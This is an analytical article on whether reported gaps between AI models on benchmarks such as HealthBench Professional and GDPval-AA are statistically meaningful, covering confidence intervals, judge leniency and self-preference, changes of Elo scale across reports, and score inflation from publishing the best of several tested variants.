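Artificial Analysis gives reasons for much of its method. It labels the two submissions A and B at random to limit position bias and any bias towards a particular model. For AA-Briefcase, a related test with the same three pairwise judges, it says the panel is meant to reduce favouritism towards models from a judge's own family. After a balanced first round, it mostly matches models with similar ratings because those comparisons are the most informative.

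Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether the GDPval-AA intervals account for the choice of tasks. For Code2Video-AA, another of its pairwise tests, it warns that the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between tasks or repeated runs. If the same is true of GDPval-AA, the published intervals are too narrow. Each model completes each task once, so additional comparisons reuse the same 220 submissions per model.

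### Which gaps are resolved

A gap counts as resolved here if its 95% interval excludes zero, which is a more lenient standard than a resolution ratio of 1. For HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, the calculation requires the standard deviation of a model's scores across prompts. Neither company reports it, so the table uses an assumed value of 30 points. For GDPval-AA, the calculation combines the published intervals, and the correlation is between the errors in the two ratings.

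| Comparison | Gap | Interval, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench Professional** | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9 | ±3.6 | ±2.6 | ±1.6 | if correlation exceeds 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5 | 2.5 | ±3.6 | ±2.6 | ±1.6 | if correlation exceeds 0.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.3 | ±3.6 | ±2.6 | ±1.6 | yes |
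| Claude Opus 5 over Mythos 5, raw | 3.1 | ±3.6 | ±2.6 | ±1.6 | if correlation exceeds 0.27 |
| **HealthBench** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5 over Mythos 5, raw | 4.6 | ±1.2 | ±0.8 | ±0.5 | yes |
| **GDPval-AA v2.1** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Muse Wonder Full | 9 | ±36 | ±26 | ±16 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max over xhigh setting | 30 | ±34 | ±24 | ±16 | if correlation exceeds 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 over Sonnet 5.5 (xhigh) | 4 | ±30 | ±22 | ±14 | no |
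| Claude Opus 5.5 over Claude Opus 5 | 136 | ±32 | ±23 | ±16 | yes |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably large enough to distinguish from noise. The scores of neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro had correlations of 0.45 or more, and a model is likely to do well on many of the same prompts as its predecessor. But judge noise lowers the correlation, and the standard deviation is a guess. If it were 40 points, the correlation would have to exceed 0.64 for the lead to be distinguishable from noise. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the standard error of the paired difference.

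The 2.5-point lead over Fable 5 is less certain, because the gap is smaller and models from different companies tend to be less correlated. The judge and the leading model are also both from OpenAI, so self-preference could account for some of the lead. The 11.3-point lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is far outside random error at any correlation.

More prompts make smaller gaps detectable. In Anthropic's results on HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations, Opus 5 scored 67.1% and Mythos 5 scored 62.5%. Even if each model's scores had a standard deviation of 50 points and the two sets were uncorrelated, the confidence interval for the difference would be only about ±2 points. However, the gap shows only that the judge, Opus 4.8, gave Opus 5 more points before any adjustment for length. The adjustment lowered Opus 5's score by 9.3 points, about twice its lead.

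Opus 5.5's 9-point lead over Muse Wonder Full on GDPval-AA would be statistically significant only if the errors in the two ratings had a correlation above 0.94, which is implausible. The correlation is more likely to be near zero, and it could be negative, because a win in a direct match raises one rating and lowers the other. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 9-point lead corresponds to winning 51.3% of comparisons. Detecting an advantage this small with 80% power would take about 11,700 tasks with one decisive verdict each.

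A modest judge bias could also produce the whole lead. One of the three judges is Claude Opus 5. If its verdicts favored submissions from Claude models by about 4 percentage points and it judged a third of the comparisons, the bias would raise Opus 5.5's overall win rate by 1.3 points, or about 9 Elo points.

Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5 by 136 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 69% of comparisons. Even if we counted only one verdict for each of the 220 tasks, the 95% interval for that win rate would run from about 62% to 75%, so noise is unlikely to explain the lead. Self-preference is also an unlikely explanation, since Opus 5 is itself a judge and would be expected to favour its own work. DeepSeek's October version has a similar lead of 146 points over plain V4.1 Flash, the model that Artificial Analysis uses to fix the scale at 1600. The DeepSeek update was therefore clearly an improvement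 by these judges' standards, but the data don't show how it ranks against Sonnet 5.5 at the xhigh setting.

Some gaps are too small to be significant, whatever the correlation between the two models' results. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a pass rate of 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each have 41.7%. Each model answers 60 questions three times, and a panel of three judges grades the answers by majority vote, so those rates are 79 and 75 passes out of 180. In the best case for Fable 5.2, it passed everything that Astra passed plus four more answers. If two equally good models differed on four answers, one of them would pass all four one time in eight, so the gap cannot be significant.

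### Why a score from another report is not a paired comparison

Companies often have to compare a new model with a rival that somebody else tested. Suppose one company reports model A's score from judge X and another reports model B's score from judge Y. The difference between the published numbers is then

true gap + (leniency of X − leniency of Y) + random error.

A judge's leniency cancels out of the comparison only if the same judge scores both models. If different judges score them, even pairing the results prompt by prompt doesn't remove the difference in leniency, because it shifts every paired difference by the same amount.

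Anthropic and OpenAI report scores for Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional that differ by 3.4 points, which is more than Astra's lead over its predecessor. Anthropic reports a length-adjusted 59.8%, averaged over five trials, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. OpenAI ran the model itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and got 56.4%. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.5%, is 0.7 points above Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5, but the gap is 4.1 points when both scores come from OpenAI.

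OpenAI says it re-ran the Claude models to follow the benchmark's intended procedure. Artificial Analysis also uses GPT-5.4 as the judge on this test, to match OpenAI's original implementation. Anthropic gives no reason for choosing Opus 4.8. Part of the 3.4-point difference may be due to chance, because each company generated its own answers, or to different reasoning settings. The rest could be because Opus 4.8 is more lenient with every model or because each judge favours its own family. Only one model was scored by both judges, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

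The two reports imply opposite rankings. Anthropic reports Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5 by 3.1 points, while OpenAI reports Opus 5 behind Fable 5 by 4.5 points and describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards. The safeguards are unlikely to explain the reversal, since refusals would be more likely to lower Fable's score than raise it. The choice of judge may explain part of the reversal. Response length could explain all of it, because Anthropic compares raw scores and OpenAI adjusts for length.

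In Anthropic's test, the length adjustment took 13.6 points off Opus 5's score, which implies that its replies averaged about 6,600 characters. If Fable's replies were about 2,600 characters shorter, the adjustment alone would reverse the order. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the system card that Opus 5's replies tend to be longer than desirable in some sensitive conversations. The ranking may therefore depend on the length adjustment, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B on AlpacaEval.

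Scores within a single table may not be comparable either. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.1%, 2.8 points below the older Fable 5. When Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5, which scored lower overall. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated Fable 5's refusals. The lower score may reflect refusals and their replacements more than the quality of Fable 5.1's own answers.

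Elo ratings are especially easy to misread across reports, because they have meaning only relative to other models on the same scale. In July, Anthropic reported a GDPval-AA rating of 1861 for Opus 5, from tests run by Artificial Analysis. On the November leaderboard, the same model is rated 1730. The benchmark's version and scale had changed, so the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5 got worse. Muse Wonder Full is rated 1857 on the November leaderboard, 127 points ahead of Opus 5, but the two models would look tied if that rating were compared with Opus 5's from July.

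The scale had changed before. The original GDPval-AA used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* dates the next version, which set a new baseline for the ratings, to 15 June 2026. The rise in the top score from 1428 to 1866 therefore combines real progress with changes of scale, and the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

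### Reporting the best of several variants

A comparison with the same judge and prompts can still mislead if a developer tested several variants of a model and published only the best score. Suppose K variants are equally good and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the true value by σ times the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. This excess grows with K, but more and more slowly.

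Messing simulated this using the error sizes from a task in which judges rated political ideology from 1 to 5. A developer who tried ten configurations and reported the best gained 0.26 points on average, which implies a σ of about 0.17. The other rows below use the same σ.

| Variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Inflation on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
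| 5 | 1.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.26 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.42 |

The row for 27 matches a real case. Messing cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest-scoring one. He estimates that 27 variants produce "roughly 40%" more inflation than ten, which is too high. The expected maximum rises from 1.54 to 2.00, an increase of 30%, or 27% using Messing's slightly lower figure of 1.95 for 27 variants. An increase of 40% would take about 40 variants. The error doesn't affect his main point, because most of the inflation is already there with ten.

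These figures also don't estimate how much Meta gained. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, so its random errors have different sources and sizes from those in Messing's simulation. Meta's variants may also have differed in quality, in which case picking the highest score would tend to pick a better model, though its published score would still exaggerate its quality.

In Messing's simulation, 73% of the variance that a developer could exploit came from differences in how strict the judges were. Averaging three judges therefore cut the inflation by 30%, while averaging eight versions of the instructions with a single judge cut it by only 12%. Averaging three judges with five versions each cut it by 46%. This source of inflation exists only if developers can choose their judge. HealthBench Professional has an intended judge, but the Opus 5 system card shows that a company can use a different one.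 Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic tried several judges and kept the most favourable.

Testing variants on the same prompts reduces the inflation, because they share part of the error. If their errors have correlation r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the running example, one model's win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 3.4 points above their true average if the errors were independent, 2.4 points at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.5 points at 0.8. If a developer compares that checkpoint with a rival tested once, selection alone could therefore produce much of a 3-point lead.

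OpenAI's table involves a mild form of this selection because, according to a note below it, each score is the maximum at any reasoning effort. If OpenAI tried about the same number of settings for each model, most of the inflation would cancel in a comparison, but its announcement doesn't report how many it tried or which one produced each score. The best setting may also differ from test to test, so a model's column may combine results that no single setting achieved. Artificial Analysis avoids part of this problem by listing settings separately, so Opus 5.5 appears on its leaderboard twice, at 1866 and 1836.

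Any crowded leaderboard also ranks many noisy scores, so its top entry may owe its place partly to chance. The first six entries on GDPval-AA range from 1866 to 1830. If six models were equally good and had independent errors of the published size, chance alone would typically spread their ratings over about 32 points, close to the 36 observed. Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting is clearly separated only from Qwen4 Max, which is seventh at 1809, and the entries below it.

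A developer can remove the inflation by choosing the best variant on one set of prompts and publishing its score on another. If no new prompts are available, the developer can generate and judge new answers to the old ones. This removes the inflation from lucky answers and verdicts, but not the inflation from choosing a variant that happens to suit those prompts.
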